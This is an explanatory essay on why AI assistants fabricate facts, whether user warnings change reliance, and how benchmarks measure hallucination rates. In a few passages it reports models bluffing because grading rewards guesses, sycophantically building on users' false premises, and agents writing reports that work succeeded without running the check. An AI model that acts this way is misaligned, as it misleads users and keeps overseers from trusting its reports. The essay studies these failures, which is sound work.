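# Fabricated answers from AI assistants, and whether warnings change how far people rely on them

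## What fabricated answers are, and how trust differs from reliance

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. The answers are often right, but they sometimes contain invented facts, figures, events or sources, which tend to read as smoothly as the rest. The companies that make the assistants post notices asking people to check the answers. Researchers disagree about whether those notices change what people do with the answers.

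One example comes from West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham in England. In October 2025 it was preparing for a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv, and it wanted to keep the visiting supporters away. On 24 October it gave the city's safety advisory group, which advises on crowd safety, a written report on the risks. The report said that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain was against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but that match never took place. West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that day, according to Gizmodo's *British police used Microsoft Copilot for faulty report that led to ban*. The chief inspector of constabulary later investigated, and someone from the force told his inspectors that the sentence came from a search with Microsoft Copilot. The interviewee called it "an AI hallucination", according to Cooke's report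 to the Home Secretary, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026).

In January 2026, the notice under Copilot's input box read "Copilot is an AI and can make mistakes", according to Galaxus' *Co-pilot invents football match and triggers scandal in Great Britain*. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot blamed by UK police chief for controversial soccer fan ban* includes a Microsoft spokesman's reply that Copilot links to its sources and encourages users to review them. Whoever ran the search in October presumably had a similar notice on screen. But the police report that repeated Copilot's sentence carried no such notice when senior officers approved it and the advisory group received it.

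The group decided to ban visiting fans on 16 October, before the report containing the invented match. Some press accounts, including Windows Central's, wrongly present the match as the cause of the ban. But the group's chair meant to use the report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", as Cooke quotes, so a decision was supposed to rest on a document containing the false sentence. A police letter of 10 October, six days before the ban, also contained questionable claims, and the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) traces some of its material to an AI search as well.

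### Fabrication, misleading content and the quarrel over names

A *fabrication* here means a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. The West Ham match is one example. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists wrong dates and definitions as well as made-up quotes, studies and references. Models also invent figures. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, the researcher Sam Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarize a paper he had co-written. Claude's summary included the claim that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study of poetry workshops about environmental change. It had nothing to do with memory, and the number 27% appears nowhere in it. Illingworth caught the error only because the paper was his own, and he remarks that a precise figure is the kind of detail that makes a sentence feel checked.

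The falsehood need not start with the model. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) opens with a case from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above some search results, cited an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as if it were true. A person invented the bees, but that makes little difference to someone reading the summary.

*Misleading content* is harder to catch. It leaves a false impression through framing or omission, even when no sentence is false. Suppose someone asks whether a food supplement works, and the assistant accurately describes three trials that found a benefit but leaves out seven that found none. A reader could check every sentence, find no errors, and still reach the wrong conclusion about the supplement. OpenAI's page also warns that ChatGPT may present a single perspective as absolute truth or misrepresent the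 weight of scientific consensus.

Most researchers call fabrications "hallucinations", but in people a hallucination is a false perception, and a language model is not perceiving anything when it produces a wrong date. The computer scientist Mary Shaw also objects that the term humanizes the software and makes plain errors sound like idiosyncratic quirks. Some authors prefer "confabulation", which in neurology means filling gaps in memory with invented material, without any wish to deceive. That term fits better because it describes gap-filling, though it too describes a human mental process. The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue for "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, meaning speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. On their account, it is an accident whether a model's statement is true or false. If they are right, a reader has no reason to expect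 a false sentence to look different from a true one.

Shao argues that much of what researchers know about countering misinformation may not apply to AI systems, because it assumes a human communicator with beliefs and motives, and these systems have no intent or agenda to expose. The programmer Simon Willison, in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, agrees that people should resist treating these systems as persons. But he argues that new users come to direct harm when they mistake invented answers for facts, so he would rather tell them bluntly that ChatGPT will lie to them, even though this is technically inaccurate, than lecture them on why "lie" is the wrong verb.

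### The warnings people meet

The most common warning is a line of small type near the box where people type questions. Inside Telecom's *How to Correct ChatGPT When It's Wrong* gives ChatGPT's as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info". Gemini's is "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it", which BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* describes as a persistent footnote. These are *general warnings*, fixed notices that are the same for every answer. A *specific warning* marks a particular answer, passage or kind of question as more likely to be wrong. A general warning appears under correct and invented answers alike, so it doesn't help readers choose which answers to check.

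The companies give stronger warnings on their help pages, which users have to seek out. OpenAI advises, "Use ChatGPT as a first draft, not a final source", and cautions that the model may express high confidence even in incorrect answers. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?* says, "Users should not rely on Claude as a singular source of truth". It also asks users to scrutinize high-stakes advice and to open the sources Claude cites, which may contain context missing from the summary. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini "may sometimes produce inaccurate, offensive, or inappropriate information", and tells users not to treat its responses as professional medical, legal or financial advice.

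Terms of use go further still, though presumably fewer people read them. Microsoft's terms for Copilot, in a version from October 2025, included the sentence "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only", followed by an instruction not to rely on it for important advice. Versions going back to 2023 had similar language. ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms claiming chatbot is for entertainment purposes* reported that Microsoft confirmed it would change the wording after it drew some amusement online. Such a clause may help the company's legal position, but it seems poorly suited to helping a person decide whether a particular football match happened.

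Other warnings appear within the answer. An assistant may write "I'm not certain of this date", which is a specific warning if the phrase appears mainly where errors are likely. If it appears in every reply, it is a general warning, even though it is inside the answer. Warnings also differ from labels. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to inform people that they are dealing with an AI system, and to make AI-generated content identifiable. Such a label identifies the source of a text but doesn't indicate whether the text is accurate.

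Literacy lessons try to teach people about the assistants before or between uses. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* explains that ChatGPT can make things up even when it provides sources. It may misquote them, mix details from different places, or fill a gap with something plausible. According to the guide, this happens more often when a question is ambiguous, involves very complex or specific details, or depends on recent information. That part of the lesson is closer to a specific warning than to a general one, since it names kinds of question. This is harder for the reader, though, who has to remember the lesson weeks later and recognize that a question is one of those kinds.

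### Trust, skepticism, verification and reliance

Whether a warning "works" can mean at least four different things. The distinctions below are adapted from a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, with trust added.

*Trust* is a person's attitude that the assistant is accurate; researchers usually measure it with rating scales. *Skepticism* means recognizing that an answer may be wrong or needs checking. *Verification* is checking an answer against another source, whether or not the check finds the error. *Reliance* is letting the answer affect what one decides or does.

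Low trust does not always make people skeptical of an answer, skepticism does not always lead them to check it, and checking does not always lead to a better decision. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant how much notice her landlord must give before raising the rent, and it answers "two weeks" when the law in her country gives her two months. She might rate AI assistants as fairly unreliable in a survey and still not doubt this answer, because two weeks sounds reasonable and she is thinking about the rent. Conversely, someone who thinks highly of an assistant may double-check a dosage out of habit.

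Or she may doubt the answer but not check it, because the landlord wants a reply tonight. This is skepticism without verification. Something similar happened in Birmingham. On 9 October the chair of the safety advisory group wrote to the police that there had been "challenge" to the proposed ban, and asked for a clearer rationale. The police replied with the letter containing the AI-derived claims. In the view of the Home Affairs Committee, the group then failed to test what it had received, although the disorder around an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam was a matter of public record.

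Suppose instead that the tenant looks the rule up. She may land on a page about another country that also gives two weeks, and wrongly conclude that the assistant was right. She may find the correct figure but still pay the increase early to avoid a quarrel. If she rejects the assistant's answer without checking it, just because she dislikes it, her decision would look prudent to an observer who saw only the outcome.

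Lower trust ratings after a warning do not show that people made fewer bad decisions. Even when a study finds that fewer people followed wrong answers, it has not shown that they checked anything.

### Measuring reliance

People rely on an assistant because its answers are often good, so reliance is not a fault in itself. *Over-reliance* is following the assistant when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting it when it is right. *Discernment* is the ability to tell true answers from false ones, which is different from doubting all of them more.

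Suppose an assistant gives twenty answers, fourteen true and six false, and a user accepts them all. After seeing a warning, she rejects half of the true answers and half of the false ones. Her over-reliance, measured by the false answers she accepts, drops from six cases to three, so the warning would look successful in a study that counted only those cases. But she now also rejects seven true answers, and the number she judges correctly falls from fourteen to ten. She is no better at telling true answers from false ones, because she accepts both at the same rate. A second user, who rejects five of the six false answers and only one of the fourteen true ones, can tell them apart.

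Designers of these products know about the problem. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, an entry in the company's collection of design examples, presents Gemini's disclaimer as a technique that could reduce over-reliance. It adds that such measures can backfire, and urges designers to test them with a system's actual users.

Where the answer is a number, researchers can measure reliance by degrees. They ask for a first estimate, show the assistant's advice, and ask for a final estimate. The *weight of advice* is then

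weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a person guesses that a bridge is 400 metres long, the assistant gives 600, and the person settles on 550. The weight of advice is (550 − 400) / (600 − 400) = 150 / 200 = 0.75, so the person moved three quarters of the way toward the assistant's answer. A value of 0 means no movement and 1 means full adoption. The value can exceed 1 if the person overshoots the advice, or fall below 0 if they move away from it. It is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate.

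The calculation doesn't use the bridge's true length. Moving to 550 metres was a large improvement if the bridge is 590 metres long and over-reliance if it is 410, but the weight is 0.75 in both cases. To measure discernment, an experimenter has to mix accurate and inaccurate advice and compare the weights people give to each. If a warning lowers the weight from 0.75 to 0.5 for good and bad advice alike, people have become less willing to follow advice but no better at telling which advice is good.

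Researchers hold four views on what changes people's reliance on AI assistants. Some hold that general warnings help people spot false answers, and others that such warnings have little effect on behavior. A third group thinks people must see or encounter fabrications before they rely less on assistants, and a fourth would focus on making answers easier to check. The groups also disagree about whether people come to doubt the false answers or all answers, and whether laboratory findings hold in everyday use.

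## How language models come to produce false statements

Language models give false answers to some kinds of question far more often than to others, so a warning can identify where people need to be most careful. The difference comes from how developers train and grade the models, and from what people ask them to do.

### Pretraining and the facts that appear once

Developers begin with *pretraining*, in which they fit a model to a very large collection of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the word that came next in the text. This produces a *base model*, which can continue almost any text plausibly. The procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true. A base model still gets many facts right, because in a mostly truthful collection the likely continuation is often the true one.

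Training on examples works well for anything that follows a pattern. Thousands of examples are enough to teach a model English spelling, including the spelling of words it has rarely met. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from a million others. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as Kalai was born in the autumn.

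Their general argument compares writing true statements with merely recognizing them. Imagine a quiz that asks of each statement, "Is it valid?" Half the items are true statements from the training text, and half are false ones picked at random from all the plausible errors. Any language model can take this quiz. If the model gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, that counts as the answer "valid", and otherwise as "error". Kalai and colleagues prove that for any base model, given training text free of errors,

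err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes something false, err_iiv is the share of "Is it valid?" items it gets wrong, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. When the last two terms are small, as they often are, the model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate on the "Is it valid?" items.

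The proof considers statements above and below the probability threshold of 1/|E| separately. Each false statement above the threshold, which is misclassified as valid, makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, over twice as much. True statements below the threshold are those to which the model assigns too little probability. A well-calibrated model gives all statements below the threshold, taken together, about as much probability as the training text does. Each true statement in this group gets at most 1/|E|, so together they get at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the group's probability must go to false statements.

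Birthdays show how tight the bound can be. Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model classes every date as an error, including the right one. The right date makes up half the quiz, so err_iiv is 0.5. There are two valid responses (the true date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates, and δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or about 0.995, close to the model's actual error rate of 364/365, or about 0.997.

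The δ term needs more explanation because the later argument about whether fabrication is inevitable depends on it. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. The theorem needs a weaker condition, which is that the statements above the threshold have the same total probability in the model as in the training text. Pretraining pushes a model toward this. If the model gave that whole group too much or too little probability, scaling the group's probability up or down would improve its predictions, and training tends to find such easy improvements. So these errors can arise even when pretraining works as it should.

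For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues can estimate the error rate by counting. They borrow an idea from Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birds in a naturalist's notebook belong to species she has seen only once, then roughly one in five of the birds she meets next will belong to a species she has never seen. Facts that appear once in the training text likewise indicate how many never appear at all. With a probability of at least 99%,

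err ≥ sr − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where sr is the share of training examples that give a fact found nowhere else in the data, N is the number of examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With a billion examples the second and third terms take only about one percentage point off that figure. With a million they take off twelve, so the result says much less about small collections. The paper also describes a calibrated procedure whose error rate is hardly above the once-only share, so for this idealized kind of fact the bound is close to the best possible.

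*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave an earlier version of the result. That version left out prompts and the option of answering "I don't know", so it was easy to object that a model could decline to answer. The bound in the 2025 theorem holds even when the training text includes "I don't know" as an answer.

The theory explains why models seldom get Einstein's birthday or a country's capital wrong, since these facts appear often in the training data. It fits invented references less well. Authors publicize their work, so an article's title tends to appear on web pages, in CVs and in other people's bibliographies. The share of titles that appear only once should therefore be low, yet references have been among the best-known fabrications. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes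 hallucinations* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, and suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database would. That may well be right, but it is an after-the-fact explanation that doesn't predict how often models will invent references.

A poor fit between model and task better explains other errors. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Models process text in chunks called tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly answered 1. Real training text also contains falsehoods, which a base model may copy. The theorems assume there are none, so actual error rates may be higher than the bounds.

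### Grading that rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers turn the base model into an assistant through *post-training*, which uses example conversations, people's ratings of answers, and tasks with checkable results. They do this partly to reduce fabrication, with some success. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models for the fabrication that remains.

Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p for answering and 0 for saying "I don't know". Any guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, even a guess at a date with a 1 in 365 chance. Of the ten widely used tests the paper reviews, nine are of this type. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses on a ten-point scale.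 Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to an answer that doesn't help with the problem and 5 or 6 to a fair answer with factual errors, so "I don't know" could easily score lower than a partly invented answer.

The remedy is an old one from exams, a penalty for errors. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen level of confidence. The expected score for answering is then

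p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2; the *Nature* version has 3.) A guess with a 60% chance of being right then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model does better to abstain. A guess with an 80% chance scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and is worth making. At t = 0.9 the penalty rises to 9.

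Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in each question, so that a model can adjust to it as students do. They would add the penalty to established tests rather than write new tests for fabrication, because developers can ignore a separate honesty test if the well-known leaderboards all reward bluffing.

The scoring method can change which model ranks higher, as two OpenAI models show. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the remaining 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. O4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if each error subtracts one point, it scores −56.2 per hundred questions against −4.8 for GPT-5-mini. Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only right answers would count and that they should always make their best guess. GPT-5-mini now answered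 nearly everything and got 21.8% right against 20.2% for o4-mini, whose earlier lead had come from guessing more often.

The same article tests a simple safeguard on four frontier models of the time. Each model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. For GPT-5, this cut accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28 with a one-point penalty for errors. The pattern was the same for Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard in all four cases. When the questions stated how errors would count, models scored higher with the safeguard at every penalty. Without it, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 or 9 points, worse than a program that answered "I don't know" to everything.

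This is good evidence about incentives but weaker evidence about causes, because nobody in these experiments trained a model under the new scoring to see whether it fabricated less. Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described the underlying work as "entirely theoretical". According to the *Nature* article, fabrication has fallen substantially since the early models, during years when the leading tests mostly ignored it. Developers evidently respond to something besides leaderboards, perhaps complaints from customers. The scoring argument explains why progress might be slower than it could be, but it does not show that scoring is the main obstacle.

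### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Post-training teaches models to decline some questions, and researchers have begun to trace how this works inside them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a stand-in for the model that is easier to interpret, made of *features*, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognizable concept. They traced which features strengthen or weaken others, then checked the result by turning features up or down in the original model.

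One experiment used an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. Haiku behaves like a base model when a prompt lacks the usual conversational format, and in that setting it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When a user asked in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, the model responded with an apology and a statement that it could find no record of him.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the apology to a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, while features for known people and topics weaken it, which allows the model to answer. When asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the model replied "Basketball", and the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive. When the researchers turned up the "known" features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly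 random sport, in some cases chess. When they turned the "known" features down in the Jordan question, it sometimes gave words such as "Underspecified".

Fabrication can happen when this switch misfires. When asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that other people wrote. Some of the "known" features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them, the "can't answer" features became active again and the model eventually declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less familiar name and one of the study's authors. Apparently the model recognized Karpathy's name, and this switched off the refusal even though the model couldn't reliably name one of his papers.

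If this holds more widely, models are most likely to give false answers about half-familiar subjects, such as people and places whose names appear often in the training text when the particular fact appears once or never. A completely unknown name triggers the refusal, and the model has usually learned the facts about celebrities.

It is less clear how widely this explanation holds. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from the successes. They had to turn features up or down a lot to change the answers. Turning on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, though their account suggests it should have been. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

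Some other work supports these findings. Ferrando and colleagues had earlier found features for known and unknown entities in Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, and showed that these features affect whether the model treats a question as one it can answer. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* extends the experiments beyond English. In Arabic, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering still worked on this wrong fact. This fits the idea that the mechanism responds to familiarity, whether or not the stored fact is correct. In August 2025, Anthropic's researchers described a further complication on their site, Transformer Circuits Thread. They found that asking a model to play a child strengthened the "I don't know" features for a question it could otherwise answer.

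Two studies from the second half of 2026 are harder to reconcile with this account. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on questions with and without an available answer. Just before a model wrote its first word, the researchers compared its score for the most likely word to begin an answer with its score for the most likely word to begin something like "I don't know". The difference correctly predicted whether the model went on to answer in 97.6% of cases.

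This difference also helped predict whether a question had an answer. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question at random, it ranked them correctly 81% of the time on average. The models still leaned toward answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision through each network's layers and found that the parts favoring an answer acted early, while those favoring abstention acted late and were often too weak to reverse the outcome. Strengthening the late parts a thousandfold hardly reduced the unsupported answers.

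In Haiku, the refusal is on by default and a familiar name turns it off. In these ten models, the push toward an answer builds first, and the refusal comes late and is often too weak to stop it. The findings may not strictly conflict, since the studies used different models and different kinds of questions. Nguyen and colleagues used questions about things nobody can know and passages with the relevant part missing, while Anthropic's team used unfamiliar names. Still, it seems unsafe to say that models in general refuse by default.

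Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, raises a different doubt, about whether models refuse questions because they lack the answers. He put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model. It answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and refused 147. All the refusals were for questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions mentioned a year. It refused none of the 153 obscure questions about earlier events, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars, though it got about two thirds of them wrong. The model seems to have learned to refuse questions that mention a recent date.

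Kazei could also make this model begin a refusal by shifting its internal state in one direction, but only about a third of those openings became real refusals, and in the rest the model went on to give an answer. Shifting it the opposite way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers unchanged. He looked for a distinct internal sign of fabrication and found none. In this model, fabrication appears to be the ordinary process of answering with the fact missing. That would help explain why correct and incorrect answers also look alike to a reader. Their average word probabilities were about 0.90 and 0.86, with heavy overlap.

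Another model he tested, Llama 3.2 3B, had a much clearer internal signal of whether its answer would be right. Kazei points out that Llama 3's developers had found questions the model answered confidently and wrongly, then trained it to refuse them. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. This is a single comparison between models that differ in many ways, but it suggests that developers can strengthen the signal through training. They can also use the signals a model already has. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small add-on program to read the relevant parts of each network and decide whether to answer or abstain. The program chose correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference did, and it wrongly abstained 2.5 times less often.

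### False premises, poor sources and misreported work

People also put false statements into their questions, usually by mistake, and models often build on them. In *Multi-model assurance analysis*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short case descriptions of the kind a doctor might enter, each with one invented detail, and had doctors check them. The invented details included a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign", according to HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*. The researchers gave the cases to six models, which repeated or elaborated on the invented detail instead of questioning it 50% to 82% of the time, depending on the model.

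The researchers then added one line cautioning the model that the information might be inaccurate. The average rate of inventions fell from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best performer, fell from 53% to 23%. Changing the *temperature*, the setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words, made no significant difference, so the inventions were not just the result of chance.

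That line is in effect a general warning given to the model instead of its user. It helped considerably, but the average model still accepted more than two in five of the invented details. It also raises the same problem of discernment as a warning to people. A model that questioned every unusual laboratory test would do very well on these 300 cases, but it would also needlessly challenge a doctor who had ordered a real one.

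The models in that study are now old, but the weakness has persisted. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a larger study from February 2026, with more than a million prompts and nine models. Those models could also repeat false medical claims that the researchers had placed in realistic hospital notes or social media discussions. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) used 45 questions about orthodontic entities that don't exist. They object to counting all inventions alike, since a clinician would act differently on a made-up citation than on a made-up treatment protocol.

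Pretraining probably explains part of this behavior, because writers who mention a patient's serum neurostatin usually go on to discuss it and rarely question whether it exists. Post-training may add to the effect. Much of it relies on people's ratings, and if raters prefer answers that agree with them, it will strengthen a model's tendency to agree, which researchers call *sycophancy*. If the tenant in the earlier example tells her assistant she is fairly sure the notice period is two weeks, an answer that builds on her belief is a likely continuation of the text and also one she would welcome.

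Many assistants now search the web before they answer, a method known as *retrieval*. This helps with rare facts, since the model can read the fact off a page instead of recalling it. But the page may be false, as with the April Fool's joke about the bees, or it may be accurate but not contain the answer. Nguyen and colleagues used three question sets, two of which test this second problem. One pairs questions with passages that look relevant but leave the answer out, and the other removes one of the documents that a chain of reasoning needs. The models often answered anyway. The invented West Ham match also came from a search with Copilot.

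Assistants that work as agents carry out tasks with many steps, such as editing files and running programs, and then describe what they have done. That description is generated text like any other. If most such reports say that everything works, a model may well write the same, whether or not it ran the check. The grading problem also applies to agents. Kalai and colleagues note that on SWE-bench, an influential set of 2,294 programming problems, a faulty repair and an admission of uncertainty both score zero. An agent therefore gains nothing by reporting that it is stuck. They add that language models used as graders sometimes mark long, wrong answers as right, even in mathematics, so a confident false report can occasionally earn full marks.

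### Whether fabrication is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model can be free of fabrication, which a number of writers have denied. Two of them also wrote the earlier paper *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, whose title suggests that fabrication is unavoidable. The group's counterexample is a program with a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it never fabricates because it answers "I don't know" to everything else.

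This is consistent with the theorems, because they are about calibrated models. The bound subtracts δ, so a model can reach an error rate of zero if δ is large enough. The question-and-answer program has a very large δ because it says "I don't know" far more often than any natural collection of text does. Pretraining keeps δ small, so base models have to err. Post-training does not have to keep δ small, and often doesn't. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and less so afterward. A trustworthy assistant therefore ought to be badly calibrated in this technical sense. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that models can avoid fabrication by abstaining. OpenAI also rejects the idea that only the largest models could do this.

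The claim that false statements are inevitable is true in a weaker sense. Kalai and Vempala observe that a model that gives every possible text some positive probability, as most do, will sooner or later produce a false one. The rate of these errors is what matters, because nobody needs to worry about an error that turns up once in a trillion answers.

A more serious argument concerns breadth. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, and by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, showing that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The question-and-answer program avoids errors by giving up nearly all of that range, and hardly anyone would pay for it. A useful assistant has to attempt many questions it has not seen before, and it will get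 some wrong unless it can very reliably tell good answers from bad ones.

Present models can't do that yet. GPT-5-mini declined almost two thirds of the SimpleQA questions, which prevented many errors, but it still answered 57% of the rest incorrectly. Retrieval would help with a lot of these questions, but it can't supply a birthday that no page lists or help a model count letters. Kalai and colleagues add that when a search finds nothing convincing, the usual scoring still favors guessing.

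Fabrication is therefore not mathematically inevitable, but assistants that answer a wide range of questions will probably continue to fabricate for some time. How often current assistants do so has to be measured. Even the theory's ideal model could give misleading answers, because the theorems count a response as an error only if it contains a falsehood.

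## How often current assistants fabricate, and in what forms

Published error rates for AI assistants range from under 1% to over 50%. Most of that spread comes from differences in what testers ask the models to do and how they count failures, so a company would struggle to choose one honest number for its notice.

### What the "hallucination rate" measures

Many of the figures in the press come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the firm's test of factual knowledge, which began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. Models have to answer these difficult questions from memory. In October 2026 the firm removed the questions that had become too easy.

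The firm uses the results to calculate a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current leaderboard, defines as

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right, so the rate measures how often a model that lacks the full answer gives a wrong one instead of declining. The table shows recent results for leading models. The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

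| Model | Effort setting | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | maximum | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and those for Opus 5.5 and for Carbon at high effort come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The other two Gemini results come from the leaderboard. The figure for Fable 5.2 is calculated from its leaderboard results, which were 79% of questions right and a net score (percentage right minus percentage wrong) of 67. It therefore got about 12% of all questions wrong, which is about 57% of the 21% it didn't get right.

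Fable 5.2 has the highest net score of any model on the leaderboard and also one of the higher hallucination rates in the table. This is possible because the rate ignores how much a model knows. The share of all questions that a model gets wrong is

share wrong = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Suppose Model A answers 60% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 50%, so it is wrong on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of all questions. Model B answers 40% correctly and has a hallucination rate of 10%, so it is wrong on 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%.

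A person reading an answer also needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. If neither model gives partial answers, Model A answers 80 of every 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, or one in four. Model B answers 46 and gets 6 wrong, about 13%. Fable 5.2 answers 91 and gets 12 wrong, also about 13%. On these questions, Fable 5.2's answers would be about as dependable as Model B's, and it would answer about twice as many, although its hallucination rate is nearly six times as high.

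A model that knows very little can also have a low rate, and a program that declined every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current leaderboard, at 8%. The even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, on an older version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

These rates have fallen since the test began. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which launched the test, all but three of the models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead despite a rate of 88%, and interprets such a rate as a sign of overconfidence more than of ignorance. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose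 by four points. The firm then made the test harder, so the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later may not mean the model got worse. Claude improved despite the harder questions. Fable 5.1 got about 24% of the older set wrong, and Fable 5.2 got about 12% of the newer set wrong.

### Why the figures differ so much by task

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra a "hallucination rate" of 4.2% and later changed it to 2%. Artificial Analysis reported 51% for the same model. The gap presumably comes from different questions and a different denominator.

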